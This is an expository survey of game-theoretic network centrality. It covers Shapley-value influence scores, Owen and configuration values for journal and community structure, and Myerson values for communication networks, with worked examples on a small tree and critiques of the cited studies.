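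Either model gives a cooperative game in which a coalition's value is the expected number of nodes active at the end if its members are the seeds. Narayanam and Narahari (2010), in *A shapley value-based approach to discover influential nodes in social networks*, used the Shapley value of such a game to choose seeds. The same two researchers had proposed the co-authorship game in 2008, when Narayanam published as Suri. As Tarkowski and colleagues explain, Narayanam and Narahari based the 2010 game on the linear threshold model and estimated the scores by simulation. They tested the method on four artificial networks and six real ones, and reported that it was more powerful and efficient than well-known alternatives.

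Simulation is slow here because the Shapley value averages over random orders of arrival, and the worth of each coalition in each order is itself an average over random spreads. Computing the worth of even a single coalition exactly is #P-hard in both models, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems where finding one may already be difficult.

### Following the spread backwards

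Chen and Teng (2016), in *Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality*, found a much faster way to estimate the scores. Their method uses the fact that all the chance events can take place before the spread begins. In the cascade model, they toss a coin for every directed link, weighted by the link's probability, and keep only the links that succeed. Tossing early doesn't affect the odds, because each link gets at most one attempt. For the threshold model, Kempe and colleagues showed that it is enough for each node to keep at most one incoming link, chosen with a probability equal to its weight. In both cases, a coalition activates exactly the nodes it can reach along the remaining links.

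Now pick one of the n nodes, v, at random. The set R of nodes that can reach v along those links, including v itself, is called a reverse-reachable set. A program can build R by working backwards from v and tossing coins only for the links it reaches.

A node u acting alone activates v exactly when u is in R, so the expected number of nodes that u activates is

n · P(u is in R).

For the Shapley value, the argument is the same as in the coverage game. A coalition activates v as soon as it contains any member of R, so the credit for v goes to whichever member arrives first. If u is in R, its average credit is therefore 1/|R|, and otherwise it is 0. Because the Shapley value is additive, these credits can be averaged over the coin tosses and added up over all n choices of v:

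φ(u) = n · E[ 1/|R| if u is in R, and 0 otherwise ].

To score the example tree, we can set its link probabilities with the weighted cascade, a common choice that gives each link into a node of degree d a probability of 1/d. Suppose v is A. B is certain to be in R, because A has no other neighbour. C is in R with probability ½, and if it is, D and E each join with probability ⅓. So half the time R is just A and B, and each gets half the credit. C gets credit only the other half of the time, and shares it with at least A and B. Doing the same for every v gives the following scores.

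| Node | Influence alone | Shapley value | Coverage game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| C | 4 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| D | 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| E | 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A node's influence alone is its degree plus one. This holds on any tree with these probabilities, because a node activates one other node on average through each of its links. The Shapley value separates A from D and E, as it does in the coverage game, but the gap is now very small.

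The coverage formula is the special case in which every attempt succeeds but the spread stops after one step. R is then the closed neighbourhood of v, with 1 + d members, and the expected value becomes the sum of the terms 1/(1 + d). If every attempt succeeds and the number of steps is unlimited, every node in a connected undirected network reaches every other, so R always contains all n nodes and each node scores exactly 1.

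### Equal influence in both directions

The same thing happens with uncertain spread if each link has the same probability of working in both directions. Chen and Teng show that every node then has a Shapley value of 1, whatever the network looks like. A single random draw can decide whether a link works in both directions or neither, since the spread never needs to cross it both ways. The working links divide the network into separate pieces. In a piece of s nodes, each node is in R for s choices of v and gets 1/s of the credit each time, for a total of 1.

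If every link in the example tree works with probability ½ in both directions, C alone activates 2.75 nodes on average and A only 2, but both have a Shapley value of 1. Chen and Teng admit that this may seem counterintuitive. They illustrate it with two separate networks, one of 10 nodes and one of 3, in which activation is certain. A node in the larger network can activate all 10 nodes, but so can any of the other 9, so every node in both networks has a Shapley value of 1. They also argue that equal influence in both directions is unrealistic, and that people regard the centre of a star as important partly because it influences the other nodes more than they influence it.

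That is plausible for opinions, but less so for an infection that passes equally easily in either direction between two people. For such a disease, the Shapley value doesn't show whom to vaccinate first. The cancellation also depends on giving equal weight to every coalition size. Influence alone is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the empty coalition, and it does distinguish the nodes. Chen and Teng suggest looking for a measure between the two, and semivalues that give more weight to small coalitions are obvious candidates.

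### Conditions that single out each score

Chen and Teng also prove that each of the two scores is the only one that meets a certain list of conditions. The list for the Shapley value has five:

- The names of the nodes make no difference.
- The scores add up to n.
- If two nodes have no influence on any others, removing one of them doesn't change the other's score.
- If chance selects one of several processes of spread, a node's score is the average of its scores in those processes, weighted by their probabilities.
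- If a node v becomes active only when all r members of some group are seeds, and there is no other influence, v scores r/(r + 1).

To illustrate the last condition, suppose a person will buy a product only if two particular friends both recommend it, so r = 2. In a random order, the buyer adds 1 to the coalition's value unless both friends have already arrived, which happens with probability ⅓. The buyer's Shapley value is therefore ⅔, and each friend's is 7/6. If each person were scored only by how many people they can reach alone, counting themselves, all three would score 1, because neither friend can persuade the buyer without the other.

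Scoring a node by the influence it has on its own satisfies the condition about averaging over processes. This score has two other conditions. A node without influence on others always scores 1, and so does a member of a group like the two friends, unless it is the only member. In that case, it gets credit for everyone it activates.

Chen and Teng conclude that influence alone is a poor measure when people need encouragement from several others, and the example supports them. But the figure r/(r + 1) is hard to accept as self-evident. They derive it from Nash's theory of bargaining by giving the group a bargaining weight of 1/r, on the grounds that needing every member's agreement weakens the group. A different weight would give a different figure. Their formula for reverse-reachable sets doesn't cover the example, because it requires that any one member of R can activate v, and here it takes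 two. So the fast method is unavailable in the cases where the Shapley value has the clearest advantage.

### Estimating the scores by sampling

Where the formula applies, the algorithm generates many reverse-reachable sets. For each set R, it adds 1/|R| to the running total of every node in R. It then multiplies each total by n and divides it by the number of sets. Adding 1 instead of 1/|R| estimates each node's influence when it is the only starting node.

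The harder part is deciding how many sets to generate. The user chooses an error ε and the number k of top nodes that matter most. Small scores take more sets to estimate accurately, so the algorithm first looks for a lower bound on the k-th highest Shapley value. It tries n/2, then n/4 and so on, generating more sets each time, until the estimates support the bound. It then discards these sets and generates new ones, because reusing them would bias the result. The algorithm doesn't need to store any set, which saves a lot of memory on large networks.

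The estimates are correct on average and add up to exactly n in every run. If the k-th highest Shapley value is at least 1, the following error bounds hold with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, which can be raised by taking more samples. For nodes above the k-th highest value, the error is at most ε times the node's own value. For the rest, it is at most ε times the k-th highest value. In tests on two of the smaller networks, the errors were far lower than these bounds. With ε set to 0.5, the average error for the top 50 nodes was within 5%, measured against a run with ε set to 0.01.

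Chen and Teng then ran the algorithm on networks of users of the film site Flixster (29,357 nodes), computer scientists linked by joint papers in the DBLP database (654,628 nodes), and LiveJournal bloggers (4.8 million nodes and 69 million links). They compared it with IMM, a greedy method that also uses reverse-reachable sets but is designed to find a good set of seeds rather than score every node.

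| Network | Link probabilities | Shapley value (seconds) | Influence alone (seconds) | IMM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixster | Learned from ratings | 25 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| DBLP | Weighted cascade | 838 | 61 | 18 |
| DBLP | Based on PageRank | 594,752 | 28 | 337 |
| LiveJournal | Weighted cascade | 8,296 | 268 | 55 |

A little over two hours for LiveJournal is practical, but the test in the third row took almost seven days. In that test, a link was more likely to work from a node with a high PageRank (a relative of eigenvector centrality) to one with a low PageRank than in the other direction. Many nodes could each set off nearly the same cascade of more than 90,000 others, so they shared the credit, and the 50th highest Shapley value was only about 5. The algorithm needed a large number of sets to estimate such small scores, and many of the sets were huge.

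### How much the rankings differ

On a network of 679 data-mining researchers, the two scores gave mostly the same top ten. One exception was Christos Faloutsos, who came third by Shapley value under the PageRank-based probabilities but was not in the top ten by influence alone. The choice of probabilities changed the rankings more than the choice of score did. Philip S. Yu, who had the most co-authors (63), came first on both scores under the weighted cascade and the PageRank-based probabilities. With probabilities learned from the researchers' topics, Yu was not in the top ten on either score.

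For the large networks, Chen and Teng took the 50 highest-scoring nodes as seeds and simulated the spread 10,000 times. On Flixster, seeds chosen by Shapley value reached 8.3% more nodes on average than seeds chosen by influence alone, and both did much better than seeds chosen by degree. IMM generally did at least as well, and in some cases noticeably better.

In the DBLP test with PageRank-based probabilities, the node with the highest individual influence activated about 95,000 others, and further seeds added very little. The node with the highest Shapley value ranked around 68,000th by individual influence and activated only about 77,000. It took four seeds chosen by Shapley value to match the first node's spread. An advertiser with a single free sample should therefore have chosen by individual influence, even though the Shapley value identified a node that is harder to replace.

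### Greedy selection and parallel computing

In *How good is the Shapley value-based approach to the influence maximization problem?* (2014), Adamczewski, Matejczyk and Michalak had already compared the Shapley value with greedy selection. They considered Narayanam and Narahari's tests very preliminary, because the scores were only approximate and the method was too slow for networks of more than about 15,000 nodes. Their own tests used both models of spread and seed sets of 2% to 30% of the network.

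One of their methods adjusts the coverage scores as it chooses seeds. It leaves out the term for a node covering itself, picks the node with the highest score, removes that node and its neighbours, and lowers the scores of nodes that had been given credit for reaching them. This solves part of the overlap problem. In the earlier network, where the two top-scoring hubs shared all their leaves, the method would take one hub and then a centre from another part of the network. This pair covers 122 nodes, compared with 32 for the two hubs and 182 for the best pair.

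The other method builds on an existing technique called LDAG. For each node v, LDAG picks out a small part of the network that contains most of the influence on v and has no cycles, so the spread within it is easy to compute. LDAG then selects seeds greedily. Adamczewski and colleagues instead estimated Shapley values within each small part and added them up.

Greedy LDAG found the best seeds on every network, for every number of seeds and in both models. The Shapley version was almost as good, and the adjusted coverage scores were close behind on the larger networks. But because the Shapley value is additive, separate computers can each work on some of the small parts and then add their results. Greedy selection has to choose one seed before it can calculate what the next would add. Adamczewski and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear how much time the Shapley version would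 save.

### Dividing the credit among seeds already chosen

The Shapley value has a more natural use once the seeds are fixed. A company that has hired several influencers has to decide how much to pay each one, and it wants the payments to add up to its budget. *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (Shen, Gilad and Roy, 2026) treats only the seeds as players. A coalition of seeds is worth the expected number of other nodes it activates when the remaining seeds are absent.

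Suppose two influencers share a follower, and each independently has a ½ chance of persuading that person. With probability ¼ both succeed and get half the credit each, and with probability ¼ only the first succeeds and gets all the credit. The first influencer's expected credit is therefore ⅛ + ¼ = ⅜, and the second's is the same. Together they get ¾, the chance that at least one succeeds.

If followers don't pass the message on, Shen and colleagues can compute the exact shares quickly, because each follower is a separate small game. Their program took 27 seconds for a million seeds on a network of 3.1 million nodes. If the message can travel two or more steps, computing the exact shares is #P-hard. The difficulty comes from averaging over all coalitions of seeds, since the expected spread of any one coalition over two steps is easy to compute.

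For longer spread, they adapted Chen and Teng's formula by dividing the credit for each node among the seeds in R alone. The calculation took 41 seconds for a million seeds on the same network. On two smaller networks, its average error stayed below 4%, while simulating random orders gave errors of up to 68%.

Shen and colleagues also applied the method to the Twitter accounts of 475 members of the US Congress, with probabilities estimated from their interactions. Among the ten accounts with the most outgoing links, Steve Scalise's ranked fifth by number of links but first by Shapley value, at 1.04. Chuck Schumer's ranked fourth by links and seventh by Shapley value, at 0.38. Shen and colleagues attribute Schumer's low score to overlap with the other seeds. But the ten scores add up to only 6.3, so together the accounts would activate about six of the other 465. With so little spread, there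 may not be much overlap, and weaker links could explain Schumer's low score just as well. Comparing each score with the account's influence alone would show which explanation is right, but their table lists only out-degree and PageRank.

In another test they selected 50 seeds greedily. The 48th seed had the second-highest Shapley value, and the first seed ranked only 11th. The rankings differ because greedy selection credits the first seed with every node it can reach, including nodes that later seeds could also have reached, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit for those nodes. The greedy choices weren't necessarily bad, but a company that paid its influencers according to the order in which it picked them would overpay the early ones.

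## Ranking authors by their papers and their journals

The influence scores in the last section gave every order of arrival the same weight. But nodes often belong to existing groups, such as teachers in schools or research papers in journals. Szczepański, Michalak and Wooldridge (2014), in *A Centrality Measure for Networks With Community Structure*, argue that a node's importance should depend on its group as well as on its own links. They tried this on a citation network of 2,084,055 publications and 2,244,018 citations, in which each of 22,954 journals, conference proceedings and books forms a community. Tarkowski and colleagues apply the argument to authors, saying that a top contributor to weak venues is not necessarily a good researcher, and that someone with fewer papers, but in top venues, may deserve a higher rank.

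### Communities that arrive together

The method uses the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977. It is the Shapley value with a restriction on the order of arrival. The communities arrive in random order, and all the members of one community arrive, also in random order, before any member of the next. A node's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orders.

Suppose the communities in the example tree are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The order B, A, D, C, E counts, but B, D, A, C, E doesn't, because D comes between B and A. As Wiese (2010) explains in *Applied cooperative game theory*, the number of orders that count is the number of ways to arrange the communities, multiplied by the number of ways to arrange the members within each. Here, 2! × 2! × 3! = 24 of the 120 orders count.

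For a formula, let m be the number of communities and c the number of nodes in i's own community. If R is a collection of other communities, write Q(R) for all the nodes in them. Then the Owen value of i is

Owᵢ(v) = Σ ( |R|! · (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ) · ( |S|! · (c − |S| − 1)! / c! ) · ( v(Q(R) ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q(R) ∪ S) ),

summed over all collections R of other communities and all sets S of other members of i's community. The first two factors are the Shapley value's usual weights, applied first to whole communities and then to the members of i's own. If every node is a community of its own, or all nodes are in one community, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value.

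He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, list the five conditions Owen used to single out the rule. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition are Shapley's, and two weaker conditions replace symmetry. Members of the same community get equal scores if they make the same marginal contributions, and two communities get equal totals if they make the same marginal contributions to every collection of other communities. Two nodes with identical marginal contributions can therefore have different scores if they are in different communities. They also cite Winter's result that the scores in a community add up to the Shapley value the community would get if whole communities were the players.

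The coverage game, in which a coalition is worth the number of nodes in it or adjacent to it, gives these scores in the tree:

| Node | Shapley value | Average if {A, B} comes first | Average if {C, D, E} comes first | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.08 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.58 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

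B gains the most because of its link to C. B, C, D and E can each cover C, and in the plain Shapley value each gets a quarter of the credit for it. Now {A, B} arrives first half the time, and B is its only member adjacent to C, so B gets half the credit for C and the other three share the rest. B's share of the credit for covering itself falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because A and B now split one half of that credit and C gets the other half. B's net gain is 1/6.

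The same argument works for any node u. If the closed neighbourhood of u contains nodes from k communities, and r of those nodes are in i's community, then i gets 1/(k · r) of the credit for u. C gains too, because it is the only member of its community next to B. A, D and E have no links to the other community, and each loses 1/12.

*New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) describes a two-step calculation that gives the same scores. The first step finds what each subset of a community would get against the other communities if the community's remaining members were absent. Against {C, D, E}, A alone would get 1.5, B alone would get 2, and A and B together would also get 2. The second step treats these figures as the worths in a small game between A and B and takes the Shapley value again. A adds 1.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an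 average of 0.75. B adds 2 or 0.5, for an average of 1.25. B scores higher because it could get the community's full 2 without A.

### Whether a strong community helps its members

Szczepański and colleagues set out to measure how much belonging to a strong community raises the importance of an otherwise weak node. In the tree, the coverage game doesn't show this effect. {C, D, E} is the stronger community, with a total of 3 against 2, but D and E score less than they would without communities. B is in the weaker community and scores more than it would without them.

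This is because a node's score depends only on which other nodes can cover the nodes it covers. Suppose the community {C, D, E} gained a member elsewhere in the network, at the centre of a star with 100 leaves. The community's total would rise by about 50, but the new member would receive all of the increase, and the scores of D and E would stay the same.

Other games reward the weaker members of a strong community. In a majority vote among the five nodes, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least three members and 0 otherwise. The plain Shapley value gives every node 1/5. If the two communities vote as blocs, a member of {C, D, E} always casts the third vote, whichever community votes first. C, D and E then get 1/3 each, and A and B get nothing. So the effect of a community depends on the value function, and a function that counts neighbours is a poor choice for showing that a good journal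 raises its papers' scores.

### Different weights for communities and members

The Owen value gives equal weight to every number of communities that may already have arrived, and to every number of members within the node's own community. Szczepański and colleagues let both sets of weights vary, as semivalues do for single players. They call the resulting rules coalitional semivalues:

φᵢ(v) = Σ β(k) · α(l) · (the average marginal contribution of i to k whole communities and l members of its own),

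summed over all possible k and l. The weights β(k) add up to 1, and so do the weights α(l), which may differ from one community to another. Several rules that other researchers had already proposed are special cases.

| Rule | Weights between communities | Weights within a community |
|---|---|---|
| Owen value | Shapley | Shapley |
| Owen–Banzhaf value | Banzhaf | Banzhaf |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value | Banzhaf | Shapley |
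| Symmetric coalitional p-binomial semivalue | Each other community is present with probability p | Shapley |

Of these, only the Owen value always distributes exactly the worth of the whole network. The last two rules in the table still divide each community's own score exactly among its members, because they use the Shapley weights within each community.

The choice of value can change a ranking. Szczepański and colleagues scored the five best-connected members of a karate club, a network of 34 people in two communities. The Owen value ranked a member listed with 11 neighbours third, at 1.47, and one with 10 neighbours fourth, at 1.37. The Owen–Banzhaf value reversed their order, with scores of 0.47 and 0.88, and so did the p-binomial rule with p = ¼, with scores of 1.65 and 2.38. Under that rule the other community is present a quarter of the time instead of half, so links into it add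 more to a member's score. The member with 10 neighbours probably has more such links. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value gave the same scores as the Owen value, as it always does when there are only two communities.

### What happened to the top papers

For the citation network, Szczepański and colleagues used a weighted form of group degree. A set of papers is worth the total weight of its neighbours outside the set, and a paper's weight is 1 divided by the number of papers that cite it. They compared rankings by each paper's individual worth, its Shapley value and its Owen value. The Owen values are quick to compute even on a network of this size, because the time needed grows in proportion to the total number of papers and citations.

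Szczepański and colleagues followed the 11 papers that ranked highest by their worth alone. Most moved only a little in the other two rankings, but the papers in 5th, 6th and 8th place fell sharply under the Owen value, at least one apparently to below 1,000th. These three came from much less powerful venues than the other eight. They conclude that the Owen value reflects whether a paper belongs to a weak community.

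The formula suggests a different explanation. Group degree differs from coverage only in leaving out the members of the set, which lowers each paper's score by its own weight under both the Shapley and the Owen value, so the strength of a venue as a whole still doesn't affect the score. The three papers must have fallen because they were linked to other papers in their own venues or shared neighbours with them, or because other papers rose past them. A venue whose papers all have the same neighbours will also be weak, so weakness and shared neighbours may well occur together. But a paper in an equally weak venue, with no links to the other papers there and no neighbours in common with them, would score at least as high under the Owen value as under the Shapley value.

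It is also unclear what the original ranking measures, because Szczepański and colleagues don't specify whether a paper's neighbours are the papers it cites or the papers that cite it. If they are the papers it cites, its worth alone is the β-measure from the study of domination, and a paper scores well by citing many papers that few others cite. If they are the papers that cite it, a citation from a rarely cited paper counts for more than one from a highly cited paper, and a citation from a paper that nobody has cited has no defined weight. Neither version clearly measures merit. The data are also thin, with barely more than one citation per publication, whereas a typical research paper cites dozens.

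### What would count as validation

Tarkowski and colleagues write in their review that the Owen value has a significant advantage over other centralities in ranking authors. Their evidence is the comparison with the other two rankings, which shows that the rankings differ but not which is best, because the study has no independent measure of merit. It also doesn't identify the three papers that fell, so a reader who knows the field can't judge whether their lower positions are justified.

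A real test would compute the scores from citations up to a certain year and compare them with something outside the data, such as later prizes or the opinions of specialists. Papers on which the rankings disagree would be the most informative. Later citations would be easier to collect, but they are weaker evidence because a well-known journal attracts readers to good and bad papers alike. The test should also include a simple baseline that uses the same information without game theory, such as a paper's citation count multiplied by the average for its venue.

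It is also not obvious whether the correction should favor papers in famous journals or those in obscure ones. A widely cited paper from an obscure journal gained its citations without a famous journal's readership, so someone could reasonably rank it higher.

### Authors who publish in several journals

The nodes in the study are publications, although the review describes the result as a ranking of authors. The Owen value requires every node to be in exactly one community, so journals can serve as the communities for papers but not for most authors, who publish in several. Adding up the scores of each author's papers could produce a ranking of authors, but Szczepański and colleagues did not do this.

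Another approach is to let communities overlap. In 2006 Albizuri and colleagues extended the Owen value to this case and called the result the configuration value. The communities still arrive in random order, and a node arrives with whichever of its communities comes first. Tarkowski, Szczepański and colleagues (2016), in *Closeness Centrality for Networks with Overlapping Community Structure*, allowed other weights, as in the coalitional semivalues, and combined the rule with closeness. They found a way to compute the scores in polynomial time and applied it to public transport in Warsaw. The nodes are stops and the communities are lines, so a stop where several lines meet belongs to several communities.

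Overlap can change the scores a good deal. If C also joins {A, B} in the example tree, the communities become {A, B, C} and {C, D, E}, and the configuration value in the coverage game is 0.67 for A, 0.92 for B, 2.58 for C and 0.42 each for D and E. C's score was 1.67 when it belonged only to {C, D, E}, although its links were the same. Its score rises because it now always arrives with whichever community comes first, when most of the tree is still uncovered.

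This is reasonable for a bus stop, since a stop on two lines comes into use as soon as either line opens, but it is harder to defend for authors. A researcher could raise their score by publishing in one more journal, even if the extra paper brought no new co-authors, citations or readers.

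## Power gained from one's place in a communication network

In all the games so far, any set of nodes could form a coalition, even A and E in the example tree, which are three links apart. That is reasonable for two hospitals or two people with free samples, who don't need to talk to each other, but less so for people who have to coordinate. Myerson's *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977) assumes that players can cooperate only if links connect them, either directly or through other members of their coalition.

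A coalition then falls into connected parts, and it is worth the sum of what the parts are worth separately:

vᴳ(S) = Σ v(K), summed over all connected parts K of S.

Suppose v(S) = |S|², so large groups achieve more per member than small ones. Without the network's restrictions, {A, B, D, E} would be worth 16. In the tree, its connected parts are {A, B}, {D} and {E}, so it is worth only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If C joins, all five nodes are connected and the worth rises to 25. The Myerson value of a node is its Shapley value in this restricted game.

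### Two conditions that determine the value

Myerson also derived this value from two conditions on how payoffs depend on the links. Component efficiency requires the members of each connected part of the network to share exactly what that part is worth. Fairness requires a new link to change the payoffs of the two members it connects by the same amount. Myerson's value is the only rule that meets both conditions on every network.

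A chain of three nodes, X–Y–Z, shows how the conditions determine the payoffs when v(S) = |S|². A node without links gets 1. Two linked nodes share 4 and must gain equally from their link, so they get 2 each. The whole chain is worth 9. Without the link X–Y, X would get 1 and Y would get 2. Fairness requires the link to raise both payoffs equally, so Y must still get 1 more than X. By the same argument, Y must get 1 more than Z. The payoffs of X, Y and Z are therefore 2⅔, 3⅔ and 2⅔.

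The general proof is similar. Suppose two rules meet both conditions but disagree on some network, and consider such a network with as few links as possible. The rules agree if any link is removed. By fairness, putting the link back doesn't change the difference between the payoffs of its two ends, so that difference is the same under both rules. Since this holds for every link, the two rules' payoffs can differ only by the same constant for every node in a connected part. Component efficiency makes that constant zero, so the rules agree on this network, which contradicts the assumption.

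The Myerson value meets the fairness condition because a link affects only coalitions that contain both of its ends. The two ends therefore play interchangeable roles in the link's effects, and the link changes their payoffs by the same amount. The value also has a property that Myerson called stability, which means that a new link never lowers the payoff of either end if v is superadditive (two separate coalitions are worth at least as much together as apart).

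### Power with and without the network

A high Myerson value may come from a node's position or from something the node would have had anyway. Gómez, González-Arangüena and colleagues (2003), in *Centrality and power in social networks*, separated the two by defining centrality as a difference:

centrality of i = Myerson value of i − Shapley value of i in the unrestricted game.

Suppose that A has something to sell, E is the only buyer, and the sale is worth 1. If everyone could talk to everyone, A and E would get ½ each and the others nothing. In the tree, A and E can trade only if B and C pass messages between them, so the Myerson value gives each of the four ¼. The centrality measures how much each person gains or loses from the shape of the network, which is −¼ for A and E, ¼ for B and C, and 0 for D. In a connected network these gains and losses always add up to zero, because the same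 total is divided whether or not communication is restricted.

If v depends only on a coalition's size, every node has the same Shapley value, and subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking. For v(S) = |S|², each of the tree's five nodes has a Shapley value of 25/5 = 5. The Myerson values are easy to find because |S|² is the number of members plus 2 for every pair of members. Each node gets 1 for itself. A pair counts only when the coalition contains the whole path between the two nodes, so all the nodes on that path share the 2 equally. For example, A and B get 1 each for their pair, while A, B, C and D get ½ each for the pair of A and D.

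| Node | For itself | From pairs it belongs to | From pairs it connects | Myerson value | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.667 | 0 | 3.667 | −1.333 |
| B | 1 | 3.333 | 1.667 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3.667 | 3 | 7.667 | 2.667 |
| D | 1 | 2.833 | 0 | 3.833 | −1.167 |
| E | 1 | 2.833 | 0 | 3.833 | −1.167 |

The columns for pairs follow Gómez and colleagues in splitting a node's payoff into two parts. The part from communicating resembles closeness, and the part from acting as an intermediary resembles betweenness.

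D and E now rank above A, whereas in the coverage game A ranked above them because of its remote position. Here, a remote node has to share more of its earnings with intermediaries. A needs one intermediary to reach C and two to reach D or E. D needs one to reach B or E, and needs two only to reach A.

A new link between A and C would raise both their scores by the same amount, 0.667, as fairness requires. D and E would gain 0.167 each from their shorter route to A. B would lose 1.667, because A could reach the rest of the tree without it. Stability guarantees only that the two nodes joined by a new link do not lose from it, so a third node can still lose a great deal.

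B loses exactly what the others gain, because component efficiency fixes the total at 25. Skibski, Michalak and Rahwan argue in *Axiomatic Characterization of Game-Theoretic Centrality* (2018) that fairness makes sense for a centrality but efficiency is much harder to justify. Degrees, for instance, have no fixed total, since every new link adds 2 to their sum.

### How the purpose of the network changes the ranking

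The value function is supposed to describe what the network is for. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *A game theoretic approach to group centrality*, describe three functions that Gómez and colleagues proposed:

- In the overhead game, every non-empty coalition has to pay a fixed cost of 1, so v(S) = −1. Separate groups pay separately, and connecting them saves money.
- In the messages game, members send messages to each other in pairs, and v(S) = |S|² − |S|. This gives the same centralities as |S|², because it takes 1 from every node's Myerson value and 1 from its Shapley value.
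- In the conferences game, any two or more members can hold a meeting, and v(S) = 2^|S| − |S| − 1, the number of possible meetings.

| Node | Overhead | Messages | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −1.33 | −1.23 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 2.67 | 2.27 |
| D | −0.30 | −1.17 | −1.07 |
| E | −0.30 | −1.17 | −1.07 |

On a tree, a node's Myerson value in the overhead game depends only on its degree. The number of connected parts in a coalition is its number of members minus the number of links among them, so each link saves 1, which its two ends share equally. A node of degree d therefore has a Myerson value of d/2 − 1, and A, D and E tie because they have the same degree.

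On a larger tree, the choice of game can change which node ranks first. In a line of eight nodes with a ninth linked to the second, the second node has the highest degree and ranks first in the overhead game. In the messages game, the fourth node ranks first, with a Myerson value of 11.19 to the second node's 10.72, because it is near the middle of the line and connects more pairs. If v(S) = |S|, so that nodes gain nothing by cooperating, every node has a centrality of 0 on any network.

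Flores and colleagues tried a different function on 20 monkeys that a researcher had watched by a river in Florida, linking any two that were often there together. They assumed that a monkey in a group of s dies with probability (½)ˢ and valued a group by its expected number of survivors. Four monkeys with three links each tie on degree, closeness, betweenness and the overhead game, but in this survival game one of them scores 0.94 and the other three about 0.90.

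However, two other scores in that table seem to be swapped. A monkey with one link gets 0.900, and one with three links gets 0.761. The single link is to a monkey that is linked to every other monkey with any links. The monkey with three links is therefore linked to that monkey too, so in a superadditive game its score can't be lower than that of the monkey with one link.

### The highest and lowest possible scores

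Gómez and colleagues also gave conditions on the value function under which their measure behaves as people expect a centrality measure to. Flores and colleagues proved similar results for groups of nodes, and these results also apply to single nodes, treated as groups of one.

If v is superadditive and depends only on coalition size, the centre of a star has the highest score possible in a network of n nodes. Stability explains most of this. Any network becomes a star centred on a given node if we link that node to all the others and delete the links among the others. Adding the links can't lower the node's score, and neither can the deletions, because the deleted links only provide ways around it. Deleting all of a node's own links can't raise its score, so an isolated node has the lowest score possible.

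If v is also convex, the node at the end of a chain has the lowest score of any node in a connected network. Convexity, the opposite of submodularity, means that a node's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. All three games above are convex. Along a chain, scores never fall from either end towards the middle.

In a five-node network with v(S) = |S|², the Myerson value is 9 for the centre of a star, 3.57 for the end of a chain and 1 for an isolated node. A's score of 3.67 in the example tree is therefore close to the lowest possible for a node in a connected five-node network.

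### Visiting each connected set once

Sharing the worth of each pair along its path works for simple functions on trees. *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games* (Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, 2014) presented the first dedicated algorithm for arbitrary functions and networks. The worth of every coalition is a sum over connected sets, so the algorithm only needs to look up the worth of those sets.

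The program starts from one node and follows its links. At each new node, it splits the search into two branches. One adds the node to the current set, and the other permanently excludes it. No set can appear in both branches, so the program reaches every connected set exactly once.

Suppose it has reached a connected set S with b neighbours outside it. In a random order of arrival, S can affect a node's marginal contribution in two ways. A member of S completes the set if it arrives after all the other members and before all the neighbours. The worth of S then counts in its favour. A neighbour of S absorbs the set if it arrives after all the members and before the other neighbours. The set was already there without it, so the worth of S counts against it. The probabilities of these events are the two weights:

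- for each member of S, add v(S) · (|S| − 1)! · b! / (|S| + b)!
- for each neighbour of S, subtract v(S) · |S|! · (b − 1)! / (|S| + b)!

In the tree, {B, C} is worth 4 when v(S) = |S|², and its neighbours are A, D and E. The weights are 1/20 for members and 1/30 for neighbours, so B and C gain 0.2 each and the three neighbours lose 0.133 each. These gains and losses cancel, as they do for every set that has neighbours. Only a complete component has no neighbours, so only complete components contribute to the total. This also shows why component efficiency holds. Adding up the contributions of all 17 connected sets gives the Myerson values in the table.

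If looking up v(S) takes constant time, the running time is proportional to the number of connected sets times the number of links. Whether this is practical depends on the network's shape as well as its size. A chain of 1,000 nodes has 500,500 connected sets, while a star of 50 nodes has more than 500 trillion, because its centre forms a connected set with any selection of the leaves.

Skibski and colleagues' method took an average of 67 seconds to list the connected sets of random 30-node networks in which a few nodes had many links, while the fastest earlier method took 161 seconds. The researchers also scored a sparse network of 36 people and reported that only 0.6% of its 2³⁶ subsets were connected, which would still be about 400 million. Computing exact scores for an arbitrary value function is therefore impractical for most sizeable social networks. The usual alternative is to sample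 random orders of arrival, as Flores and colleagues did for the monkeys. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) is about such methods.

### Links with a direction

If node a can send messages to node b but b can't reply, their order in a coalition matters. Two measures for directed networks therefore assign a worth to ordered coalitions. Amer and colleagues proposed one in 2007, and del Pozo, Manuel and colleagues proposed the other in *Centrality in directed social networks. A game theoretic approach* (2011).

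If the only link runs from a to b, and again v(S) = |S|², the order a, b is worth 4 because the link connects the two nodes. The order b, a is worth only 1 + 1 = 2. Averaged over the two orders, the link adds 1, and a rule is needed to credit that gain to the two nodes.

Amer and colleagues give it all to the end, so a scores 1 and b scores 2. They call their measure accessibility because it rewards nodes that others can reach. Links out of a node never affect its score, and a node with no links into it scores only what it is worth alone. As Tarkowski and colleagues explain, the measure breaks each order of arrival into runs in which every node has a link to the next, and adds up the worths of the runs.

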